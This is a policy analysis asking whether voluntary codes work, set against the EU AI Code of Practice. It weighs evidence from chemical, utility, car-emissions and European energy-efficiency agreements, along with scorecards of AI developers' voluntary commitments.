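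The Commission's own turn against regulation explains at least as much of the change in the text as the search for signatures does. At the Paris summit, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the code, Virkkunen promised that the code wouldn't create "any extra burden". The AI Office also gave the experts legal advice, and they knew that the Commission would judge their work.

The Commission also proposed to soften laws that bind companies without their signature. The same two campaign groups compared its Digital Omnibus proposals, which covered data protection as well as AI, with the positions of large technology companies, and argued in LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* that the companies had strongly influenced the package. If they are right, lobbying can weaken binding rules without any threat to withhold a signature, and it might have weakened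 the code even if signing had been compulsory.

### How could anyone isolate the threat not to sign?

There is little direct evidence that the drafters made concessions to win signatures. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, and that the drafters wanted to give them enough to get them to sign, but this is a participant's view of other people's motives. In their published notes, the drafters explain their changes by cost, legal scope and practicality, though they would have been very unlikely to admit there to making concessions for signatures.

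A day after the final text was published, OpenAI, Meta and Google were still deciding whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. The text had arrived late, after what Agence Europe called an intense lobbying campaign in *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’*. The Commission therefore had reason to worry about signatures throughout the drafting. But the companies' hesitation also suggests that the drafters hadn't secured firm promises in return for their concessions.

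A better test would compare measures according to who opposed them. Suppose firms that might not sign opposed ten measures, and firms certain to sign opposed ten others with similar arguments. If seven measures in the first group became weaker and only three in the second, the threat not to sign would be a likely cause. If seven became weaker in each group, the objections would have worked without that threat. Researchers would need the 336 submissions on the second draft, the minutes of the provider workshops and any versions that circulated between March and July 2025.

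Even then, the firms that hesitated most publicly, Meta and Google, were also among those with the most money for lobbying, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their hesitation from that of their lobbying. A comparison with a rule that binds every provider could help, such as the template for summaries of training data, which Google's paper also opposed. If the Commission weakened the template as much as the drafters weakened the code, Google's influence probably didn't depend on its signature. If the Commission didn't weaken the template but the drafters weakened the code in response to similar objections, there would be much stronger evidence that the search for signatures weakened the code.

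## Do firms that sign perform better than firms that stay out?

A code's wording matters only if signatories change what they do, so a softened text that makes them more careful can achieve more than a strict one that requires steps they would have taken anyway. Most of the evidence comes from American pollution programmes of the 1990s, because US law made factories report their toxic emissions whether or not they joined. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, members improved no faster than other firms and may have improved more slowly. Other programmes had better results, at least for some of their members.

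### Two predictions about who joins

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash compare a voluntary environmental programme to a club. A firm could make the same improvements without joining, but it wouldn't share the club's good reputation, which many members can benefit from at once. On this account, known as club theory, a programme that checks its members and punishes cheating should attract firms that can meet its standards and give them a reason to keep meeting them.

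Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, add that after joining, a firm still has to decide whether to follow the rules or shirk, and that monitoring and enforcement probably influence this decision. Their main case is ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard for which facilities can seek certification. In an analysis of about 3,700 US facilities, they found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. They report in their book that members also pollute less on average.

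Adverse selection leads to the opposite prediction, that firms that sign perform worse than firms that stay out. The term comes from insurance, where the people most likely to make a claim are often the keenest to buy cover. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, apply it to industry codes. If a trade association can't keep poor performers out, they may join to hide among better ones. After an accident or in a lawsuit, they can then point to the code as evidence that they weren't negligent. Once they have this protection, they may also make less effort, which economists call moral hazard. The protection lasts only while outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones.

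Both accounts suggest that a code needs checks, but checks may deter firms from joining. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe this tension between attracting members and upholding standards in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The public benefit depends on both how many firms join and what the programme requires of them, much as a treaty's benefit depends on its breadth and depth.

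### Why a simple comparison misleads

Firms choose whether to sign, so those that sign usually differ from those that stay out before the code has any effect. Two invented cases show how this can distort a comparison of how fast firms cut their pollution.

| Who signs | Signatories' yearly cut without the code | Signatories' yearly cut with the code | Abstainers' yearly cut | Apparent effect of signing | True effect of signing |
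|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 10% | 10% | 4% | 6 points better | None |
| Struggling firms | 1% | 3% | 4% | 1 point worse | 2 points better |

In the first case, the code looks like a success although it changed nothing. In the second, it helped the firms that signed but looks like a failure because they still improved more slowly than the firms that stayed out.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing firms of similar size, industry and past pollution, but this accounts only for differences they have measured. They can also compare each firm with itself before and after joining. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as a cautious company culture, but it doesn't help if a new chief executive signs the code and orders a clean-up in the same month.

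Another method is to find something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its pollution. If firms join because a recruiter happens to live in their city, for example, a researcher can compare firms in that city with firms elsewhere. Such factors are hard to find, and critics can usually think of another way the factor might affect pollution.

Comparisons between industries have the same weakness. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. An industry with a code may therefore have a worse record than one without, even if the code helps.

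### Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association set up Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so even a firm with a good record had reason to worry about its competitors.

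Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. One of the association's board members described its approach to compliance as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the firm had to verify the report, and the association hadn't expelled any member for falling short.

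King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that facilities had to report to the EPA, weighted by toxicity. For each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and judged each facility's performance by how far it was above or below that level.

King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in the same branch of the industry or belonged to a more polluting branch, as adverse selection predicts. But larger firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and well-known firms (measured by whether business students recognised their name or brands) were also more likely to be members. These firms had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so they had a reason to join even if others did nothing.

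After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members with similar characteristics, including starting emissions. The gap was 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8 across firms. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test had little data because it depended on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it didn't make members improve faster than non-members.

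They also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, Responsible Care could have helped clean up the industry while appearing to fail in a comparison of members with non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

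Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with the selection problem more directly. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They predicted participation partly from the characteristics of a firm's other plants and from whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. A firm that was already a member couldn't have joined the association for the sake of the programme, but it had to adopt the programme to remain a member.

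They estimated that participation raised pollution intensity, the amount of pollution relative to a plant's activity, by 15.1%. It also raised total pollution by an amount that was large compared with the average fall of 4% a year across all the plants. This is stronger evidence of harm than King and Lenox had, but it depends on early association members having no other reason to pollute differently later. The association's original purpose was to protect firms from harmful regulation, so the firms that joined early may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their pollution.

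### The 33/50 programme

The EPA launched its 33/50 programme in 1991. Firms pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. According to Innes and Sam, more than 1,200 firms joined. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* adds that only a small percentage of the firms in any industry took part, but those firms accounted for a large percentage of toxic emissions.

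These targets were clearer than anything in Responsible Care, and the public could check emissions against them. But reductions were measured from three years before the launch, so a firm could join with part of its promised reduction already complete. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) cites work by Arora and Cason and by Khanna and Damon showing that firms that had already made larger emissions cuts were more likely to join voluntary schemes. A simple comparison of firms that joined with firms that didn't could therefore credit the programme with improvements already under way.

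Researchers still disagree about how well such programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list Khanna and Damon (1999) and Bi and Khanna (2012) among the studies that found the programmes quite effective. They list Gamper-Rabindran (2006) and their own earlier work as finding them ineffective at best.

The studies may disagree because researchers record participation differently. Suppose a firm with ten plants joins, but only three of them take part. Those three cut their emissions by 20%, while the other seven cut theirs by 5%, the same as plants at firms that stayed out. A researcher who counts only the three plants as participants finds an effect of 15 percentage points, while one who counts all ten finds an average cut of 9.5%, and so an effect of 4.5 points.

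The total fall in emissions among participants is a poor measure of what the programme achieved. Some firms faced stricter federal air standards and may have cut emissions early to prepare for them. Firms could also reduce their reported releases by recycling more waste, without producing less of it.

Innes and Sam found that participants reduced pollution and that regulators rewarded them with lighter scrutiny. Firms joined partly because they expected this reward, even though the official terms promised no relief. This supports the idea that a regulator can attract signatories by scrutinizing them less. But doing the same for members of Responsible Care would have meant easing scrutiny of firms that were, on average, dirtier than others in the same industry.

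### Early joiners and latecomers

The Climate Challenge programme gives the clearest evidence that signatories of the same code can behave very differently. The US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set it up to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and the industry hoped it would make new regulation unnecessary. Each utility set its own commitment and reported on it every year. The department reviewed the reports but couldn't penalise a utility that missed its goals, and utilities could leave at any time.

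Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 joined in March 1995 after helping to negotiate the rules, 21 joined later, and 49 never joined. They found no significant difference in carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity between the 83 participants as a group and the 49 non-participants. However, early joiners had reduced their emissions significantly more than non-participants, while late joiners had not.

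To account for earlier differences between utilities, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each one was to join early, join late or stay out. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They were also more likely to belong to the industry's trade association, be among the largest sellers in their state and have invested in air pollution controls. Delmas and Montes-Sancho then used these estimated probabilities, instead of the utilities' actual decisions, to explain emissions from 1996 to 2000.

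This method works only if some of the factors that led utilities to join had no separate effect on their emissions. But Delmas and Montes-Sancho themselves argue that political pressure and public scrutiny gave early joiners a reason to make real reductions. That pressure might have produced some of those reductions without the programme, so the difference between early joiners and non-participants isn't necessarily an effect of signing.

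The size of the difference is also unclear. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report a relative reduction of 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. But in their example, a utility that joins early goes from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a fall of about 70%. The 14.1% and 70% figures are inconsistent, and the direction of the result is more reliable than either.

Late joiners had invested less in air pollution controls than either early joiners or utilities that never joined. They also had reputational reasons to join. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group listed the utility Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had promised almost half of the cuts that the United States had pledged in 1992. A utility that joined after that could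 reasonably expect few people to notice if it did nothing.

Early joiners put up with this, perhaps because they had more to lose if the programme collapsed. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that if a utility making real cuts had publicly left, it would have attracted attention and might have ended the agreement. A code can therefore keep all its signatories while some do very little.

WasteWise, an EPA programme to reduce solid waste, had a similar reporting problem. Members set their own goals and were supposed to report their progress every year, but only about 150, or roughly a fifth, did so in 1999. The EPA hadn't removed anyone for failing to report, and members could advertise their membership whether or not they reported.

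Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, surveyed all 947 members and received 106 replies. Members were more likely to report if they had joined to improve their relations with the EPA and learn about reducing waste, or if their chief executive supported the programme. They were less likely to report if they had joined because it was free. Unexpectedly, members already working with local or regional waste programmes were also less likely to report, perhaps because they had learned how little enforcement to expect.

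Delmas and Keller also concluded that later members reported less, but only those that joined in 1999 differed significantly from the first members, who joined in 1994. The survey went out in December 1999 and January 2000, so some of the newest members may not have had time to complete an annual report. Respondents were also unusually diligent, since about 60% said they were reporting. The survey shows which members were more likely to report, but it covered only members, so it can't show whether they produced less waste than organisations outside the programme.

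### Do outside checks make the difference?

ISO 14001's better record fits the prediction that certification makes members keep their commitments. King and Lenox found another contrast in the US nuclear industry, where operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, whose account King and Lenox use, called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

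King and Lenox concluded that industry codes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. Responsible Care later required every participant to obtain independent third-party certification, starting in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. He adds that effective programmes also tend to face pressure from campaign groups or a threat of government regulation.

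This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from programmes that differ in many other ways. The nuclear institute had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them, so they had less to gain by cutting corners. Facilities that apply for ISO 14001 certification may already be better run than others. A fairer test would introduce outside checks for only some members of a programme, then compare how the two groups changed.

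The EU code has features of both Responsible Care and the nuclear institute. As in Responsible Care, signatories set some of their own standards, in this case for how much risk is acceptable. But the code requires independent evaluation, with exceptions, and the Commission can fine any provider that breaches the AI Act. The studies of Responsible Care and Climate Challenge therefore show what can happen if the Commission doesn't check signatories, but they don't mean that the EU code will fail.

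### Scores for AI developers

Two recent scorecards give some idea of how AI developers behave after making commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examines 16 companies that signed the 2023 US commitments. It breaks eight broad commitments into specific actions, such as including AI systems in an existing programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, and checks whether each company has publicly disclosed taking those actions.

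OpenAI had the highest score, and the average was 54%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone could copy them to steal the model. Companies have good reasons to say little about security, but the scores depend on public information, so a company that protects its weights well and says little about how would score badly.

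Early signatories tended to score higher than later ones, as in Climate Challenge. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, also tended to score higher than non-members. But the first seven signatories were mostly large model developers, while later ones included the chipmaker Nvidia and the data company Scale AI. Some of the commitments didn't suit such businesses, and Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments take account of companies' different roles. The gap may therefore have little to do with how sincere the late signatories were. Wang and colleagues didn't score any companies that had stayed out, so they couldn't tell whether signing made a difference.

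*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including how they build them and what happens after release. Signatories of the EU code scored 11.2 points higher on average than non-signatories. Most of the difference came from disclosures about what happens after release, such as how people use the models.

Scores varied widely within each group. IBM scored high and xAI scored low among the signatories, while AI21 Labs scored high among the non-signatories and the other four scored low. With such small groups, one company can change the result. If AI21 Labs had scored 50 points lower, the average for the five non-signatories would have fallen by 10 points, and the gap between the groups would have nearly doubled.

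The index also counts xAI as a signatory, although xAI didn't sign the transparency chapter. Moving it to the other group would raise the signatories' average and probably widen the gap. But the wider gap might only reflect that companies that disclose little are unlikely to sign a chapter about disclosure, so it wouldn't show that the chapter works.

The code may have somewhat influenced what companies publish. It encourages signatories to consider making their documentation public, and they may do so to stay on good terms with the AI Office. Google's latest safety framework, for example, mentions harmful manipulation, one of the code's four mandatory risks. The AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of training data could also raise scores, but it applies to all providers, so it doesn't explain why signatories would do better.

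The scores came out only a few months after the first companies signed, and they are raw averages that don't adjust for how the companies differed before signing. IBM may have been just as open before it signed. Neither scorecard can therefore separate the effect of signing from the effect of which companies chose to sign.

A better test would score the same developers on the same questions before and after August 2025. Suppose signatories went from 40 points to 55 and abstainers from 30 to 40. Signatories would end 15 points ahead, but they started 10 ahead, so signing could account for at most 5 points if both groups would otherwise have improved by the same number of points. The abstainers' improvement matters as a baseline because the AI Act's duties began for both groups at almost the same time as the first signatures.

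Even this test would be weak because so few firms abstained. Meta and the Chinese developers also differ from most signatories in home market, business model and how openly they release their models. Researchers could also check whether firms that signed later, such as Black Forest Labs, scored higher after joining.

Measuring safety would be harder than measuring transparency. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because both had to report their toxic emissions in the same form. AI developers don't have to publish their safety test results in a common form, and reports under the code go mainly to the AI Office. The closest equivalent is the public summary of training content, which the act requires from every provider. Outsiders could use it to compare what signatories and non-signatories disclose about training data, but not how well they control the most serious risks.

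## Is the threat of law enough? European agreements on car emissions and energy use

Responsible Care and Climate Challenge had little legal backing. European governments that negotiated with industry in the 1990s usually had more to bargain with. The European Commission told carmakers that it would consider legal limits on carbon dioxide (CO2) if they failed to cut emissions themselves. The Netherlands had an energy-saving law, Denmark and the United Kingdom offered discounts on energy and carbon taxes, and German industry associations wanted to avoid a new tax. Many firms joined these agreements, but it is much less clear that they did more than they would have done without them.

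### The carmakers' commitment

In 1996 EU governments agreed that new cars should emit an average of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The average in 1995 was 186. The European Commission planned to reach the target through fuel-economy labels, taxes that favoured efficient cars and an agreement with the industry. The European Parliament opposed an agreement and asked for legal limits instead. According to the Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998), it promised in June 1998 to consider binding legislation if its talks with carmakers failed.

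A month later ACEA, the European carmakers' association, committed to an average of 140 g/km for its members' new cars by 2008. According to Transport & Environment's *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, this target was about 25% below the 1995 level and equivalent to using 6 litres of petrol per 100 km. Meeting it would close about 70% of the gap between 186 and 120 g/km, and the Commission hoped that labels and taxes would help to close the rest. ACEA also promised that some members would sell models emitting 120 g/km or less by 2000.

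Eleven manufacturers supported the commitment, including BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, but only their association, ACEA, had a target. Each manufacturer agreed merely to "make every endeavour" to contribute. In return, ACEA assumed that as long as it kept its commitments, the EU would not regulate fuel consumption or CO2. The Commission kept its right to propose a law and said it would consider one if ACEA failed.

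### Did the commitment depend on competitors?

ACEA's members sold cars in the same market as Japanese and Korean makers, which didn't belong to the association. ACEA therefore based its commitment on the assumption that efforts to cut CO2 wouldn't put European manufacturers at a competitive disadvantage. It made similar assumptions about fuel quality, the spread of efficient technology and the industry's economic health.

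The assumption about competitors was weaker than a formal condition. The European Commission welcomed the fact that ACEA hadn't made its commitment conditional on agreements with other manufacturers, though it accepted that such agreements would be the best way to satisfy ACEA. If an assumption proved wrong, the two sides could review the target, but the Commission would agree to this only after a joint analysis and after both had tried every other way to keep the target. ACEA's members were therefore committed from the start but could seek to reopen the terms if their rivals stayed out. Some AI developers' safety policies also contain clauses about what competitors do.

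The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, made their own commitments in 1999, according to the regulation that later set binding limits (European Union, 2009). Both promised to reach 140 g/km by 2009, a year after ACEA's deadline. They had to cut emissions further to reach the same target, because Japanese cars sold in the EU had averaged 196 g/km in 1995 and Korean cars 197, compared with 185 for ACEA's. But a law would have covered imported cars too, so these makers had the same reason as ACEA's members to avoid one.

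ACEA had commercial reasons to want its rivals included. Japanese and Korean makers' share of new cars in the 15 older member states rose from 12% in 1995 to 17% in 2004. Coverage was almost complete once all three associations had committed. The European Commission judged in *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2006) that manufacturers outside the commitments made no significant difference to the figures.

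### Results against the target

The following averages, in g/km, come mostly from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010).

| Association | 1995 | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA (European) | 185 | 169.2 | 164.4 | 160.7 | 159.7 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 140 by 2008 |
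| JAMA (Japanese) | 196 | 179.6 | 173.7 | 169.7 | 161.4 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 140 by 2009 |
| KAMA (Korean) | 197 | 184.2 | 183.5 | 167.5 | 164.3 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 140 by 2009 |

ACEA made almost three-quarters of its promised cut, missing its target by about 12 g/km. The Japanese and Korean makers came within 3 g/km of theirs. But in 2008 the three groups were only about 2 g/km apart. The Japanese and Korean makers had a later deadline, so their results included 2009, when the financial crisis changed what people bought and several governments paid drivers to scrap old cars. The Japanese average fell by 11 g/km that year, more than in the previous two years together.

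The Commission attributed most of the earlier reductions to better technology. Buyers also switched to diesel, which rose from 22% to 48% of new cars in the older member states between 1995 and 2004. Diesel cars averaged 155 g/km in 2004 and petrol cars 170, so the switch accounts for roughly 4 g/km of the 23 g/km fall in the overall average. Meanwhile, ACEA's cars became 15% heavier and 28% more powerful, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2007). Manufacturers used part of their engine improvements to sell bigger, faster cars, which the commitment allowed.

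The agreement may have reduced emissions despite missing its target, since nobody knows how far emissions would have fallen without it. But low participation can't explain why it missed the target, because almost every manufacturer took part and the largest group still fell well short.

### Why did almost full participation fail?

The association's average hid large differences between brands. Fiat had reached 139 g/km three years before the deadline, while Ford and Peugeot were at 151, according to the online encyclopedia article *ACEA agreement*. ACEA's average at about that time was 160, so some other makers must have been well above it. They had no individual targets, and the commitment gave Fiat no reward for being early.

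Suppose a manufacturer sells 10% of ACEA's cars and cuts its own average by 10 g/km. It pays the full cost of the cut, but ACEA's average falls by only 1 g/km. If it does nothing, its competitors share the blame for the 1 g/km shortfall. Unlike the firms in Dawson and Segerson's model, the carmakers faced no immediate tax if they collectively missed the target.

Monitoring was also mainly collective. The European Commission wrote joint annual reports with each association, at first using the industry's data and, from 2002, official figures from member states. The two sets of figures differed little, so false reporting wasn't the problem. But the Commission learned much more from the system about the associations than about their members. Even in 2010, the Commission couldn't use it to work out how far each manufacturer was from its interim targets under the new law.

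The agreement's early checkpoint was so easy to meet that it gave no warning of failure. In 1998 the Commission had said it would review the agreement and consider a law if ACEA missed an indicative range of 165–170 g/km for 2003. DieselNet's *EU* lists a wider range for the Japanese makers, 165–175, and a deadline one year later for the Korean ones. ACEA reached its range in 2000, but by 2003 it had fallen behind a steady path to its target. Steady progress from 185 to 140 would have put its average at about 157 that year, and the actual average was 162.5.

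The associations and the Commission had expected slow progress at first and faster progress later, once better fuels and new models were available. The expectation was reasonable, but it made it hard to tell a planned slow start from a failure. By 2004 ACEA needed to cut its average emissions by 3.3% a year. It managed 0.4% in 2005 and 0.2% in 2006.

In August 2006 the European Commission called the widening gap "a cause of concern" and noted that ACEA and JAMA couldn't give firmer assurances that they would meet their targets. But it concluded that all three associations had "met all the obligations" in their commitments up to 2004. The intermediate ranges were only indicative, so an association could fall far behind them without breaking any promise until the final deadline.

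The threat of legislation became concrete only in February 2007, when the European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) announced that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and that a law was necessary. The EU adopted the law in April 2009, after ACEA's deadline had passed. It set a fleet average of 130 g/km, with higher limits for heavier cars, and gave each manufacturer its own target. The limits applied to 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them only from 2015.

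This delay made the threat much weaker. Suppose that meeting the 2008 target would cost a manufacturer €100 million a year, and that a law would impose the same cost from 2012. The manufacturer would save €400 million by waiting for the law. It would meet the target early only if it expected that failing to do so would lead to a fine for the earlier years, damage to its reputation or a much stricter law.

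Progress sped up once legislation was coming. ACEA's average emissions fell by 1 g/km between 2004 and 2006 and by 7.4 g/km over the next two years. The Commission thought the law might have encouraged manufacturers to start preparing, though the financial crisis may also have affected sales in 2008. The timing supports the idea that a credible threat matters, but it can't show how much of the change the threat caused.

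The Commission also lacked information about how much the industry could do. When preparing the law, it asked companies and other interested parties what whole packages of fuel-saving measures would cost, but they gave figures only for individual measures. The Commission also cited studies showing that early estimates of compliance costs in the car industry were often too high, sometimes by a factor of two. These studies give regulators a better reason than Nemitz and Oueslati's examples to treat an industry's warnings about cost with caution.

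### Dutch covenants and a law that authorities rarely enforced

Dutch governments have made long-term energy agreements, known as covenants, with industry since the early 1990s. Firms outside them still have to obey the Environmental Management Act. Vreuls (2017) explains in *Improved energy efficiency in Dutch industrial companies through applying regulations more strictly* that the act requires organisations to carry out energy-saving measures that pay for themselves within five years. Authorities can also make larger energy users look for savings, unless they belong to the EU's emissions trading system.

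The covenants used a similar rule. Under the third, which began in 2008, an industrial firm had to write a plan every four years covering all measures that would pay for themselves within five years, and a government agency checked the plan. Signatories and non-signatories therefore had much the same basic duty, as they do under the AI Act, but signatories had to show the government how they would meet it.

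For many years, however, local authorities gave little priority to enforcing the energy rules. About 1,100 organisations, which together accounted for about a quarter of the country's energy use, still took part in the third covenant and a parallel one for large energy users. Fear of inspectors can't have been their main reason for joining. Energy-intensive firms more likely joined for the tax advantages, and companies also valued sharing knowledge with others in their industry.

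A 2013 estimate that Vreuls cites suggests that stricter enforcement could have saved 10–15% of the energy non-participants used, compared with 5–10% for industrial firms in the third covenant. This difference may have arisen because the covenant made its members more efficient, or because efficient firms were more willing to join.

Estimates of the early covenants' effect are fairly encouraging. *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement?* attributes between a quarter and a half of the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing to the covenants. It compares actual savings with a model of what would have happened anyway, and also examines how the covenants changed firms' investments. The government and industry were more enthusiastic in the 2008 covenant, published by the Dutch enterprise agency (RVO, 2008), where they wrote that energy efficiency had improved by 2% a year over 15 years.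 If the covenants caused the same share of this improvement, they added between 0.5 and 1 percentage point a year.

A separate agreement with the heaviest energy users achieved less. In the 1999 Benchmarking Covenant, they promised to be among the world's most energy-efficient producers by 2012. The government promised not to impose extra national measures on their energy use or CO2, and nearly all energy-intensive firms signed, according to the IEA's *Energy Efficiency Benchmarking Covenant*. An early assessment, *Benchmarking the energy efficiency of Dutch industry*, predicted that the new covenant would save less energy than continuing the existing ones.

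CE Delft's *Dutch Energy Efficiency Benchmarking Covenant* later found that these firms had become only half a percent more efficient a year between 1999 and 2007. Refineries, metal producers and chemical companies saved less than the consultancy would have expected without the covenant. The covenant's standard was the most efficient 10% of companies in the world, and Dutch firms were on average already 3.7% better than this when it began, so they could lose some of their lead and still keep their promise. An environmental group commissioned the study, but the study's findings agree with the earlier prediction.

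Making a tax benefit depend on progress may have led firms to carry out more of their plans. Before 2013, energy-intensive firms were exempt from the energy tax. The government replaced the exemption with a refund, which firms could claim only with an official declaration that they were making progress. In 2013, about 20% of participants in the third covenant and its parallel agreement had not carried out the measures in their plans. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 5% failed to get the declaration. The refund may explain only part of the improvement, because the two figures measure slightly different things and the agency tightened its checks at about the same time.

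The government had less success when it asked large companies in the emissions trading system to sign individual agreements that would save an extra 9 petajoules of energy. By the end of 2016 it had signed only three, and the minister told parliament that he was preparing a binding obligation instead.

Later evaluations show why meeting a target is weak evidence that a covenant worked. Trinomics, a consultancy, found that firms in the third covenant had achieved the planned improvement in efficiency. CE Delft's *Ex-post evaluation of energy efficiency covenants MJA3 and MEE* found that the covenants generally met their goals between 2013 and 2020, at a lower cost to the government than other policies. But it found no hard evidence that they had caused the improvement, and it advised the government not to continue them in the same form.

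### Danish agreements and a tax rebate

Denmark gave individual firms a clearer reason to sign. In 1996 it introduced green taxes on industry, with rebates for energy-intensive firms that made a binding agreement with the Danish Energy Agency to use energy more efficiently (Millock and Krarup, 2007, *Evaluation of the Danish Agreements on Industrial Energy Efficiency*). Firms that stayed out paid the full tax. According to the IEA's *Green Tax Package 1995*, a firm that broke its agreement had to repay its rebates and pay the full tax.

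Each Danish company answered for its own agreement, which solved the carmakers' problem of shared responsibility. The repayment rule also discouraged firms from signing just to get the rebate. But it couldn't ensure that the agreements were demanding, because the agency negotiated their content with the companies, and a firm that promised only what it already planned to do would never have to repay anything.

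The agreements' effect is hard to isolate because the government introduced other incentives at the same time. Between 1996 and 2000, it set aside about 1.8 billion kroner (€242 million) for energy-saving grants, which could cover up to 30% of a project's initial cost. A company that reduced its energy use might have been responding to the agreement, the grant or whatever part of the tax it still paid.

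### British agreements and a levy discount

The UK's Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use that began in April 2001, added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. Plants in certain energy-intensive industries could get an 80% discount by joining a Climate Change Agreement, which reduced the increase to about 3%. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, studied how joining affected plants' energy use.

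The discount was worth most to large energy users. For a plant with an annual energy bill of £1 million, the levy would add £150,000, and joining would save £120,000 of that. A plant with a £50,000 bill would save only £6,000, which might not cover consultants, monitoring and trade association fees. Plants that joined were older, larger and more energy-intensive on average, and many eligible plants stayed out.

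The government negotiated 44 agreements with industry associations, each with a target for 2010 and interim targets every two years. Plants or groups of plants then got their own targets. On average, the targets required energy efficiency to improve by 11% between 2000 and 2010. The government had expected a 4.8% improvement without the agreements, but other forecasts were 9.5% or even 11.5%, which would mean the agreements required little or no extra improvement.

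Firms easily met the targets. By 2002 they reported annual savings equivalent to 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, against a 2010 target of 2.5 million. A sharp fall in steel production explains much of this, but Martin and colleagues report that other industries also far exceeded their targets. The share of plants and groups that complied rose from 88% in the first two-year period to 99% in the third.

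The rules made compliance easier still. Industries could choose the year from which they measured their progress, and more than two-thirds chose one before 2000, so they could count savings they had already made. The government could also relax a target afterwards, for example if a firm's output fell. A firm that missed its target could buy emission allowances, usually for less than the levy would have cost per tonne of carbon. If the industry as a whole had met its target, the firm didn't need to buy allowances. About 250 plants or groups kept their discount this way in 2004.

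Martin and colleagues compared plants that paid the full levy with plants that had the discount, to find out whether the agreements saved as much energy as the full levy would have. Plants that already expected to use less energy had more reason to accept a target, so they used a quirk in the rules to make the comparison fairer. Only plants with certain polluting activities could join, so a maker of glass containers qualified but a recycler of them didn't, although both used a lot of energy. Before the levy began, energy use had followed similar trends in eligible and ineligible plants.

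Between 2001 and 2004, paying the full levy reduced energy costs as a share of output by about 18%, and electricity use by about 23%, compared with plants in the agreements. This suggests that the agreements' targets were less demanding than the full levy. The effect on CO2 is less certain. Martin and colleagues estimate a reduction of between 8.4% and 22.6%, but the lower estimate isn't statistically significant. The discount was meant to protect jobs and revenue and prevent plant closures, but they found that paying the full rate had no significant effect on any of these.

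A government-commissioned study estimated that the discount also cost £366 million a year in lost tax, equal to 44% of what the levy raised in 2003. Many large energy users signed in return for the discount, but they probably saved less energy than they would have under the full levy.

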